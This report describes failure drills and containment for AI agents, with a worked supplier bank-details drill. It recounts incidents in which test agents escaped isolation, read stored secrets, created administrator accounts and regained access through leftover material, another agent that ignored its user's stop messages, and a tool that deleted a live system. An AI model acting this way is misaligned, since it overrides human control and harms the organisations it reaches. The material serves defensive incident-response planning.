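Controllers who need an error to occur at a set time can replace the model's response with a scripted tool call. The agent's harness then sends the call as if the model had chosen it, using the agent's real credential, and the finance system's log attributes the change to the agent. This method shows what happens after a wrong decision, but not how often the model would make one.

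If a controller changed the records directly with an administrator's login, the drill would test little more than whether staff can restore data. Responders who traced the change would find the administrator's name, and the drill would not show whether the agent had permission to cause the damage. If the finance system refuses a call made with the agent's own credential, the drill ends early but has still shown that the agent cannot make that error.

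### Planning the supplier-records drill

A manufacturer has an agent that reads letters from suppliers and updates their addresses and bank details in the company's finance system. A sub-agent checks the addresses. The finance system pays approved invoices at 16:00. The company wants to know whether its staff could undo a batch of wrong bank details before the payments went out.

The planners first write down the reversal path they expect, with a person and a tool for each link:

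1. An alert appears when the agent changes more than 20 bank accounts within ten minutes, and the clerk on duty reads it.
2. The finance operations manager, or a named deputy, orders the agent to stop.
3. An engineer logs in to the agent platform and the finance system, with an emergency access account in reserve.
4. The engineer ends the agent's task, revokes its credential and its sub-agent's, and clears its queue of pending updates.
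5. A database administrator writes back the old bank details from the change log, wherever a record still holds the agent's value.
6. A second clerk compares the records with the last approved details and checks the payment file.

The planners then create 300 synthetic suppliers with ordinary-looking names and order histories, which would take the agent 100 minutes to work through at three changes a minute. Each supplier has a small approved invoice, so that the 16:00 run would try to pay it. The company owns every bank account involved, including the wrong ones. The controllers keep a list of the synthetic suppliers' numbers, and a separate block uses it to stop any payment to them from reaching the bank. The controllers test this block the day before the drill.

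Grance and colleagues describe four roles that fit this drill. An exercise director takes overall responsibility. Controllers start the error and manage the script. Data collectors watch and record, and simulators play outsiders, such as a supplier on the telephone. No one who knows the details of the test should be a responder. If the engineer who built the agent helps plan the drill, other people will have to stop the agent, which is useful to test anyway. Google kept critical staff and experts out of some of its exercises.

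Grance and colleagues recommend a script with a timed list of events, which responders do not see, and the exact messages that the exercise staff will deliver. The only message in this drill comes at 10:30, when a simulator posing as five of the suppliers asks a clerk to change their bank details. The clerk follows the normal approval process, so the changes are legitimate and the later repair must preserve them.

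**Abort conditions.** The controllers will end the drill in any of these cases:

- The agent changes a record that is not on the list.
- A payment to a synthetic supplier gets past the block.
- A real incident needs the same staff.
- The agent is still changing records at 11:40.
- Staff have not verified the repair by 15:00.

Grance and colleagues advise that any member of the test team be able to stop a test immediately if it threatens safety, data or the organisation's operations. In this drill, a data collector who sees a real supplier's record change can therefore stop the drill without asking the director. The controllers then switch off the injection and suspend the agent's access through a control that the responders do not use.

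Google normally told staff the week or month of an exercise three or four months ahead, but not the exact time. The manufacturer does the same. Senior managers, the head of payments and the head of security know the exact time, so that nobody reports the staged fraud to the police.

It is harder to decide whether to label the alerts as a test. Google sent staff real pages but tried to make clear that they were part of an exercise, because it did not want a test to take priority over a real fault. One exercise disabled the paging system itself. When the engineers undid the test, thousands of delayed pages arrived at once and nobody could tell the real ones from the others. But with a label, the manufacturer's clerk would also know that no money is at risk, and a manager who knows this may stop an agent more readily.

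The manufacturer does not label its alert as a drill. It gives staff a number to call to check whether an alert is part of a drill before they contact a bank or choose between two urgent alerts. The data collectors note every call, because response times are less realistic afterwards.

Hidden labels can help keep a drill safe without giving it away to the responders. MCP-Injector tags the responses it has altered so they are easy to trace. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removes such markers from the record before a diagnostic method examines it. The manufacturer's controllers can likewise keep a fully labelled log while the responders work from the ordinary one.

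### Running the drill

| Time | Event | What the data collectors check |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts overwriting bank details on synthetic suppliers, three a minute | The finance system attributes the changes to the agent, and every changed record is on the list |
| 10:18 | The clerk on duty notices an alert | When the alert first appeared, and whether the clerk connects it with the agent |
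| 10:30 | The simulator requests five legitimate changes | The new details, and the time the clerk enters them |
| 10:44 | The manager decides to stop the agent | Who gave the order, on what authority, and what they had been waiting for |
| 11:05 | Containment is complete | No task is running, both credentials fail, the queue is empty and no further changes arrive |
| After 11:05 | Staff restore the bank details | Which records they change, and where else the wrong details have spread |
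| 15:00 | Deadline for a verified repair | Whether the controllers must remove the synthetic invoices from the payment run |
| 16:00 | The payment run starts | Whether the payment file contains any wrong account |

At three changes a minute, the alert would have appeared at about 10:07, but the clerk didn't see it until 10:18. The data collectors write down both times, because a late alert and an unread alert need different fixes. Between 10:18 and 10:44, while the agent keeps changing records, they note whom the clerk called, who did not answer, and whether anyone believed they needed further permission.

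The data collectors take their times from the finance system's log and their own clocks, not from the agent's log or responders' memories. A laboratory experiment in Xu (2026), *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, shows why a separate record matters. Xu interrupted agents' tool calls and used a record kept at the target database to see what had happened. In a version of the system without the agent's durable log of actions and some related functions, all 170 relevant database changes lacked a matching record of completion on the agent's side.

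Another of Xu's results is relevant to how staff stop an agent. Xu crashed the system just after an action had taken effect but before the agent had recorded it as complete. In a version that kept the log but did not check the target after a crash, no action ran twice, but the outcome remained ambiguous in all 100 cases. Although Xu's study is a single-author preprint that used a simple database on one computer, an engineer who ends a task abruptly could leave the last update in the same state. So at 11:05, the data collectors look up the agent's final call in the finance system itself.

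They also test the containment. A data collector sends the finance system a harmless request to read a synthetic record, first with the agent's token and then with the sub-agent's. If either request succeeds, that credential still works. Another collector checks the queue for pending updates and the platform's settings for an automatic restart. They then watch the finance log for another 15 minutes. If a wrong change arrived at 11:12, the agent would not have been contained at 11:05, and they would correct the containment time.

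Containment does not stop the payment run, because the finance system carries it out independently of the agent. Suppose the finance system prepares a draft payment file at noon by copying bank details from the supplier records. If the administrator restores the supplier records at 13:00, the draft will still contain the wrong accounts, and staff must rebuild it or remove the affected payments before 16:00. A data collector who checked only the supplier records would miss the errors in the draft.

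Someone who took no part in the repair then checks the result against the correct final details, which the controllers have prepared for all 300 suppliers. For most suppliers, including those the agent never reached, these are the original details. For the five that the clerk updated after 10:30, they are the new approved details. An administrator who restored the whole table from a copy made at 09:59 would fail on those five. The verifier also checks that the repair has not changed any genuine supplier's record. Reversal time runs until these checks pass, even if the administrator reported finishing much earlier.

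### Repairs and repetition

The exercise staff debrief the responders as soon as the drill ends, while people still remember what confused them. Grance and colleagues recommend writing a report afterwards, but warning management immediately about any critical lapse. For instance, if the sub-agent's token still worked at noon, the company should revoke it without waiting for the report.

Each fault needs an owner and a repair date. Google asked staff to file a report on every broken thing they found, whether in procedures or code. Krishnan said that hundreds of services could generate a thousand issues, which took her team a couple of weeks to sort. She said they could close 80 to 85 per cent of them with little effort once the right people had the information. She considered a test successful only if everything worked when the team repeated it.

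The manufacturer might send the bank-details alert to a telephone that someone must answer, then repeat the drill with the same rate of errors to see whether detection improves. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* similarly uses fixed schedules of faults so that the methods it compares face matching conditions. But if the company always uses the same error, staff may learn the answer instead of the procedure, so later drills should involve different duty staff and different kinds of wrong update. The company can also run the restoration script in a copy every month, as AWS advises for fault injection, and run the full live drill less often. Grance and colleagues advise repeating exercises after changes to the organisation or its plans. Giving the agent new tools or wider permissions would also be a good reason to repeat the drill.

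### The risk of causing real harm

A live exercise may cause the damage it is supposed to prevent. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius* notes that a test of backup power for coolant pumps triggered the Chernobyl disaster. It also reports that some chaos experiments meant for a small percentage of users spread to others, and that engineers had to make an emergency stop. Google's exercises caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue.

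Advocates reply that failures will happen anyway, so it is better to face them at a chosen time with the right people present. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly prefers experiments on production traffic, because systems behave differently in other environments, but it makes engineers responsible for containing the effects. AWS recommends fault injection in both pre-production and production for cloud services in general, but for agents it advises running the monthly experiments outside production.

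At Google, engineers from different teams reviewed every test, which had to include a plan to revert it. Engineers could try a new test in a sandbox first. During the exercises, a central command centre monitored all the tests and stepped in when something went wrong. Teams whose services were already known to be unable to survive a test could declare a failure and skip it. The manufacturer should do the same if it discovers during planning that nobody keeps the old bank details. It can record the failure and start saving the details, since a live drill would add risk and teach it nothing new.

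The controllers' plan to revert the drill needs a method other than the restoration script that the responders are testing, because that script may fail. If the drill uses synthetic records, the controllers can delete all 300 suppliers and their invoices without losing anything the business needs. This is a strong reason to use synthetic records even in a company that is confident in its backups.

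Even when the drill uses synthetic records, responders can disrupt real work. An administrator in a hurry might restore the entire supplier table and erase genuine changes made that morning. A manager might hold the whole payment run, leaving real suppliers unpaid. Stopping the agent also delays the genuine updates in its queue. To limit the disruption, the company can run the drill on a quiet day and have a controller watch each responder who can change production data. If a responder is about to affect genuine records, the controller can stop them, record the intended action, and let them carry it out on a copy of the data.

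That last safeguard makes the drill less realistic, because nobody learns whether the production system would have accepted the command. This is acceptable for bank details, since the administrator can still use production access to restore the synthetic records, and the copy can show what a full restoration would have erased. The case for a live drill is weaker when the company cannot confine the action to synthetic targets, for example when an agent controls a shared network or a factory's power supply. In those cases, the company should start with a discussion and a test on a copy, and run the live version only if it has an independent way to stop the agent and restore the previous state.

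## How do detection and containment times determine the damage?

An agent that keeps making the same error adds to the damage until staff contain it, and each extra error lengthens the repair. The supplier-records drill uses invented numbers to show how delays in detection and containment add up. Two real incidents from 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems, show how hard these delays are to measure when an error is unplanned.

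### Starting and stopping the clock

Chatterjee's INFORMS column on failure drills doesn't define when detection or response begins or ends. Two companies can compare their results only if they start and stop the clock at the same events. The drill uses these:

| Interval | Start | End | In the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The target system carries out the first erroneous action | A person connects the bad outcome with the agent | 10:00 to 10:18 (18 minutes) |
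| Decision | A person connects the bad outcome with the agent | Someone with authority orders the agent to stop | 10:18 to 10:44 (26 minutes) |
| Containment | Someone with authority orders the agent to stop | The agent, its credentials, its sub-agents and its queued work can cause no further effects | 10:44 to 11:05 (21 minutes) |
| Reversal | Containment is complete | A check by someone outside the repair confirms the final state | From 11:05 |

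Small changes in how these events are defined can make a company look much faster. The alert in the drill appeared at about 10:07, so a company that counted an alert as detection would report a detection time of 7 minutes instead of 18. At 10:07, the clerk had not yet read the alert, and the agent was still overwriting three records a minute.

If a manager reviews an agent's behaviour and decides to let it continue, decision time should keep running because the errors are still accumulating. If the drill's manager had considered the alert at 10:25, chosen to wait, and changed her mind at 10:44, the decision time would still be 26 minutes.

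The end of containment is the easiest event to time incorrectly. Suppose an engineer ends the agent's task at 10:50 and reports that the agent has stopped, while updates are still waiting in its queue. If the company recorded 10:50 as the end of containment, it would log a containment time of 6 minutes instead of 21, and staff might begin repairing records that the queued updates were about to overwrite again.

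### Exposure and backlog

If an agent makes errors at a steady rate, the number of erroneous actions is:

erroneous actions = error rate × (detection time + decision time + containment time)

In the drill, the three intervals add up to 65 minutes. At three errors a minute, the agent changes 3 × 65 = 195 records.

The planners expected a database administrator to write back the old bank details from the change log with a script, which would take about as long for 200 records as for 20. Suppose the script fails and three clerks have to correct the records by hand, at six minutes each including the check. The backlog then takes:

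reversal time = erroneous actions × minutes per reversal ÷ number of staff

Repairing 195 records at 6 minutes each takes three clerks 195 × 6 ÷ 3 = 390 minutes, or six and a half hours, so they finish at 17:35. By the payment run at 16:00, each clerk has had 295 minutes, enough for 49 complete repairs. Together they have corrected 147 records, and 48 are still wrong.

Now suppose the manager gives the order 20 minutes sooner and nothing else changes.

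| | Order at 10:44 | Order at 10:24 |
|---|---|---|
| Containment complete | 11:05 | 10:45 |
| Wrong records | 195 | 135 |
| Reversal time | 390 minutes | 270 minutes |
| Repair finished | 17:35 | 15:15 |
| Wrong records at 16:00 | 48 | 0 |

The repair finishes 2 hours and 20 minutes earlier because the manager acted 20 minutes earlier. Combining the two formulas shows why. If *T* is the time from the first error to containment, *r* the error rate, *m* the minutes per reversal and *s* the number of staff, then the time from the first error to the end of the repair is:

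*T* + *rTm*/*s* = *T*(1 + *rm*/*s*)

With the drill's numbers, *rm*/*s* is 3 × 6 ÷ 3 = 6, so the total is 7*T*. Each minute of delay before containment delays the finish by seven minutes. To finish by 16:00, six hours after the first error, staff would have to contain the agent within about 51 minutes. The drill's deadline for a verified repair is 15:00, which leaves less than 43 minutes for containment. Even the faster decision would miss that deadline, and the controllers would remove the synthetic invoices from the payment run.

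A minute saved in detection, decision or containment has the same effect on the total, so the company can shorten whichever is cheapest to shorten. It could also add staff. With a fourth clerk, the original 195 records would take until 15:59, one minute before the payments.

The damage depends on the payment deadline as well as the number of wrong records. Before 16:00, each wrong record takes a clerk six minutes to correct. After 16:00, if the error were real, the company would also have to recover money from a stranger's account. Staff who realised at noon that they could not finish in time could hold payments to the suppliers whose records were still wrong. Those suppliers would be paid late, but their money would not go to someone else.

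These results depend on several assumptions:

- The agent makes errors at a constant rate, and every change it makes is wrong.
- All three clerks start at 11:05, work without a break and take the same time over each record.
- The clerks make no mistakes of their own, and nobody else edits the records they are repairing.
- The wrong bank details stay in the supplier records.

The first assumption leaves out a connection between the error rate and detection time. The company could limit the agent to one change a minute, which would cut the damage to 65 records if the staff responded just as quickly. But the alert requires more than 20 changes within ten minutes, so it would never appear at that rate. If a supplier's complaint revealed the problem after four hours, and the decision and containment took as long as before, the agent would have changed 240 + 26 + 21 = 287 records. A slow error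 can therefore do more damage than a fast one if alerts depend only on the rate of changes.

### When errors spread to other systems

The calculation changes if another system copies the wrong details, as the finance system does when it drafts the payment file at noon. If the order to stop comes at 10:44, the clerks have corrected 27 records by noon, and the other 168 go into the draft with the wrong bank details. If the order comes at 10:24, they have corrected 36 by noon, and 99 go in wrong.

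Suppose the clerks must correct each entry in the draft separately, at two minutes an entry, after they finish the supplier records. In the slower case, this adds 112 minutes and they finish at 19:27. In the faster case, it adds 66 minutes and they finish at 16:21, so the earlier decision no longer saves the payment run. If they could instead rebuild the whole draft from the corrected records in 20 minutes, they would finish at 15:35 in the faster case.

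The finance system made all of these 168 or 99 extra errors through its normal copying, after the agent had been contained. The exposure formula counts only what the agent does before containment, so staff need a second count for each system that reads the damaged records. That count keeps growing until staff correct the original records or suspend the copying. In the drill, they had 55 minutes between containment and noon to suspend the draft, which would have prevented all 168 wrong entries.

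Some copies leave the company. If the finance system automatically sent each supplier a confirmation of its new bank details, staff would also have to write to 195 suppliers, and the work would take more than six minutes per record.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In the first real incident, OpenAI was running an internal test of the hacking ability of agents based on an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's technical report gives times for dozens of events, so it is an unusually detailed record of how staff responded to agents that went wrong. The report is OpenAI's account of its own failure, although OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate the key findings.

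Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week. It did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

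On 17 July, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and informed Hugging Face that day. OpenAI therefore discovered its agents' part in the intrusion about nine days after it began, and several days after Hugging Face had detected it.

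The events of 19 July show what agents can do between an alert and a stop:

| Time (UTC) | Event on 19 and 20 July |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents have begun reading what will amount to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active test runs |
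| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. OpenAI's list of key events does not separate the time spent connecting the alert with the test from the time spent deciding what to do. Chatterjee predicted that companies without rehearsed controls would find that stopping an agent "took hours rather than seconds".

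The administrator account lasted more than seven hours after the shutdown began. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down by 23 July, but then found another saved version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. The containment date is therefore arguably 19 July if containment means stopping the agent, but 29 July if it means shutting down every related model.

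OpenAI had already stopped agents once that month. On 5 July, responders investigating an outage found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the public internet again. On 19 July, agents in a separate run found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. To contain an agent, responders have to end its current task and remove anything it left that later agents could use.

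Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board shared among agents, and also saw internet access that the company did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to one of the tests. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarised the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Measuring the company's response from the 19 July alert would leave out the May and June signals, which both came before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

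The assumption of a constant error rate also did not hold in this incident. Agents shared information and credentials, so a later agent could start from what earlier ones had found. A drill that assumes a steady three errors a minute would underestimate the damage from agents that help each other.

### The Medicare portal

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was asked to research medical spending in Australia. It gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, learned of the access almost three months later.

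Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. The agent accessed the portal between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email 35.5 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6pm that day.

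| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI notifies the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Main steps to limit further effects | OpenAI begins stopping runs on 19 July and shuts down the last known model version on 29 July | Services Australia takes the portal offline on 15 September |
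| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the Australian government |

The calculated length of the delay depends on the time zone used. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June and counts 84 days until the notification. That count probably runs from an American date to an Australian one, because early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia was still 18 June in San Francisco. In Australian time, the interval was just under 83 days. A day makes little difference here, but a company whose agent platform and finance system logged in different time zones could get its detection time wrong by hours.

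The exposure formula would greatly overstate the agent's actions in this case. Nothing in the email or the agency's early findings suggests that the agent kept returning to the portal, so the 83 days did not multiply its errors as 65 minutes did in the supplier drill. However, the delay left the vulnerability open to anyone else who found it during the 88 days from the agent's access until the portal went offline.

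Notification took more than four weeks of that time. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's own detection also failed, and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

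In the supplier drill, one company owns both the agent and the damaged records, so the clerk who notices the error can call the manager who stops it. In the Services Australia case, OpenAI controlled the agent and Services Australia controlled the portal, so both had to act to contain the agent and close the vulnerability. When an agent can reach another organisation's systems, a drill should also time how long the agent's operator takes to notify that organisation and how long its staff take to read the message. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies in Australia could choose whether to notify anyone at the time, and Albanese has since said the government will make reporting mandatory.

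### Whose record to trust

Measuring all these intervals requires a reliable record of what happened, and the agent's own account cannot provide one. In the supplier drill, the agent's history would show 195 successful updates because the finance system accepted each one, and nothing in the agent's context marks any of them as wrong. If someone asked the agent when the errors began, it would answer from that same history. It could not report effects that its tools never returned, such as the wrong details in the noon payment file.

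An agent can also give wrong answers about recovery. It may have no tool for restoring a database and no information about the administrators' backups, so it could tell staff that a change is permanent when it is not. It could also claim to have restored a record because a tool returned a success message, even if another system later overwrote the repair. Staff can use such answers as leads, but they have to check them against the affected systems before they stop timing any stage of the incident.

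An agent with enough access may also be able to change the evidence. The finance system's log is a reliable source for the supplier drill's times only if neither the agent nor its sub-agent has permission to edit it. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's monitoring tool. The technical report does not describe agents using them to alter the tool's records, but a company in that position could no longer assume those records were accurate. OpenAI's timeline also shows that temporary computing resources created by agents were deleted 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. Staff who inspected only what was still running at that point would have missed those resources.

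The company that operates the agent can be wrong too. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to Mediafax's Romanian news report *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public după ce modele sale au spart*, OpenAI later said that the model had retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. After the email arrived, Services Australia had good reason to keep reviewing its own logs for actions that OpenAI had not mentioned.

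Investigators can still use AI to examine the evidence. Hugging Face said that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It could examine traces in its own systems instead of asking the intruding agents what they had done.

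## What do exercises reveal about access and authority?

Responders may know how to repair an agent's error but be unable to start because they lack access, meaning working logins with enough rights on the affected systems, or authority, meaning the organisation's permission to use that access. The most detailed published findings come from exercises at Google and Facebook (now Meta), which tested infrastructure failures rather than errors by AI agents. Evidence about agents comes from incidents, including one at AWS and one in the mailbox of a Meta employee. These cases are too few to show how often responders lack access or authority.

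### Agents with more access than the people on duty

In the supplier-records drill, the agent can overwrite bank details in the finance system at any hour. The engineer on call looks after the agent platform and never edits supplier records, so the company may have had good reason not to give her a login for the finance system. Without one, she could stop the agent but couldn't see which records it had changed or correct them.

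In guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, the Five Eyes cyber agencies warn that organisations often grant agents overly broad permissions at the design stage, and that an agent can inherit a role nobody meant it to have. In one of their invented scenarios, a software-update agent can write to a company's whole file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which the employee had no right to do. Chatterjee argues in an INFORMS column, which offers no data, that companies add permissions for one workflow at a time without reviewing the total, and that they often cannot list all the agents they run.

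An AI agent with too much access reportedly caused a 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool made by AWS, change a live system without oversight. Kiro reportedly chose to delete the system and rebuild it. According to the report, AWS's AI tools had the same permissions as human operators, and AWS did not require a second person to review their changes.

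Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

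The two accounts differ on whether the AI was to blame, but in both the tool had more access than it should have. To avoid the same problem, a company has to test what its agent's role permits, because the design documents record only what someone intended. Amazon did not describe how staff restored the service, so the case is better evidence about the agent's access than about the responders'.

Permanent write access to the finance system is one remedy for the engineer in the supplier drill, but it would create another powerful login for someone to steal or misuse. Many companies also deliberately keep the people who run software away from bank details. Temporary access, which a second person approves and which expires after a few hours, avoids most of that risk, but the approver has to be awake when the engineer needs it. A peer-review rule like Amazon's has the same drawback if it covers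 emergency repairs.

### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that a user can run on a home computer and instruct through a messaging app. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, posted that OpenClaw was deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The evidence is her own posts and screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists the event as her report, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) raised the possibility that it never happened.

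Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue said she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent to stop it.

Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions but do nothing until she approved. She said the size of her inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. A company could make the same mistake by testing an approval rule on a copy with far less data than the production system.

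Her stop messages failed for a different reason. According to a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer, OpenClaw would have aborted its work if she had sent only the word "stop", and repeated it if several tasks were queued. The developers then widened the list of accepted phrases in version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The list now includes "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that", and covers several other languages, but the phrase still has to be the whole message. With this version, Yue's message at 6:01 should have stopped the agent, but the one at 6:02 might not have, because it contained other words.

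If the harness recognises a phrase on the list, it ends the work itself. Any other message goes to the model as more text, and the model may carry on. Even a listed phrase works only if the messaging app delivers it and the harness is working. Staff therefore need at least one control outside the conversation, such as a settings page where they can withdraw the agent's access to the mail account.

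### What a stop leaves active

Yue's agent ran on one computer, so she could stop it by going to that computer. A company's agent may have sub-agents, queued jobs and copies of its credentials on several machines, and any of these may remain active after an engineer stops the main task.

How long a credential keeps working depends on how the target system checks it. Some systems check with the service that issued an access token on every request, so revoking the token takes effect immediately. Others check only the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time written in the token, so they accept it until that time even if it has been revoked. Suppose the supplier agent received a one-hour token at 10:40 and an engineer ended its task at 10:50. On a system of the second kind, a sub-agent with a copy of the token could use it until 11:40 and, at three changes a minute, overwrite another 150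 records.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar fault in systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up. An administrator can remove a permission, but the running system keeps using its earlier decision to allow the action.

Queued jobs raise a separate problem because the program that processes the queue often has its own login. If the agent has already placed 30 updates in the queue, revoking the agent's token does nothing to stop them. Responders in the supplier drill could deal with all these cases in the following order:

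1. Disable the identities of the agent and its sub-agents at the service that issues tokens, so that they cannot obtain new ones.
2. Revoke their existing tokens. If the finance system doesn't check for revoked tokens, block the identities there too.
3. End the agent's task and those of its sub-agents.
4. Pause the queue and keep a copy of the pending updates, which investigators may need, before clearing the wrong ones.
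5. Try a harmless request with each old credential, and watch the finance system's log for further changes.

If the engineer revoked the tokens before disabling the identities, the harness might automatically request replacements. She also has to know which sub-agents exist. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity, keeping a registry of those identities, and refusing access to any agent not in it. They also advise regularly comparing the registry with the agents running. When one agent delegates work to another, the delegation should expire after a set time and leave a record of who granted it.

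Separate identities also make it easier to decide to revoke an agent's access. If the supplier agent shares a key with the payroll system, an engineer who revokes the key will also stop payroll, so she may hesitate or need someone else's approval. If the agent has its own key, she can cut it off without affecting payroll.

Revoking access does not remove what the agent left behind, such as the stored material that let OpenAI's agents regain administrator access in July. Responders also have to search for accounts, keys and scheduled jobs the agent created.

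### Emergency tools that depend on the failed system

The agencies also recommend that a central service check an agent's permission at every request, which makes revocation fast. But if that service fails, it may lock out the responders along with the agent. In Facebook's October 2021 outage, for example, which didn't involve an AI agent, responders lost their tools to the failure they were trying to fix.

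On 4 October, during routine maintenance, Facebook staff ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook (2021) said it had a tool to block such mistakes, but a bug kept the tool from working. The company's DNS servers, which help other computers find its sites, then lost contact with the data centres and automatically stopped announcing their location to the internet. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard's *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (2022).

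Engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network or the out-of-band network, a separate connection for emergencies. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Meta (2023) later wrote that responders could not open any internal system, including those for monitoring. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but physical security slowed their entry, and the routers were hard to modify even in person.

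Earlier drills helped with a later part of the recovery. Data Center Knowledge (2016) reported that Facebook created a team called Project Storm after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 led it to consider what would happen if a storm destroyed a data centre. In its "storm" drills, the company took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. By the time engineers restored the backbone in 2021, power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged equipment or caused new crashes. Facebook said staff had learned from the drills how to bring services back gradually, and no further systemwide failure followed. But it had never run a drill with the whole backbone down, so the drills had not exposed the problem that locked its engineers out.

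Meta's later exercises are more demanding, but they still remove only part of its infrastructure. Meta says its monitoring systems move their work out of a region about every 30 days. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes exercises in which engineers cut the power to large production regions without preparing them first, then waited about as long as they would in a real incident before isolating the region from the rest of the company's systems. These exercises realistically test the loss of a region, but responders can still use the network elsewhere, which they couldn't do in 2021.

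*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller incident at Meta involving an unintended dependency. A scheduler, a program that starts and stops other programs on the company's servers, depended on a data store that it also managed. When engineers released a faulty version of the scheduler, it wrongly shut down jobs that were running, including the data store, and so disabled itself. Engineers normally used the scheduler to undo releases, so they couldn't undo this one in the usual way.

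Meta engineers recovered from the incident with Belljar, a separate set of tools that could start programs without a working scheduler. The incident affected only one data centre because Meta releases changes in stages, and engineers quickly sent users' traffic elsewhere. They later moved the data store to a different scheduler. Meta also introduced regular, mandatory drills with the recovery tools, since staff rarely need them.

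Google found similar dependencies in an exercise, before a real failure exposed them. It simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the main campus. Krishnan writes in Communications of the ACM that some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, which were on the disconnected campus. Losing the data centre also disrupted the systems that check logins, and most teams were locked out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system affected by the outage.

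An organisation could try to avoid these dependencies by running its emergency tools on another company's infrastructure. Meta considered this for monitoring after 2021 and decided against it. Moving everything would have cost too much. A smaller external system would almost certainly have had different screens and features, and engineers unfamiliar with them would have been less effective in an emergency. Unfamiliarity is less of a problem for a tool with one simple function, such as disabling an agent's login, because staff can learn it in minutes and practise it often.

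The emergency access account needs the same independence. If it uses the company's normal login service, it will fail whenever that service does. If agents can read its password, as OpenAI's agents read stored secrets in July, the account may give them more power. The manufacturer in the supplier drill could keep the password offline, require two people to retrieve it, and limit the account to the agent platform and the finance system. Any use would alert the head of security, and staff would change the password afterwards.

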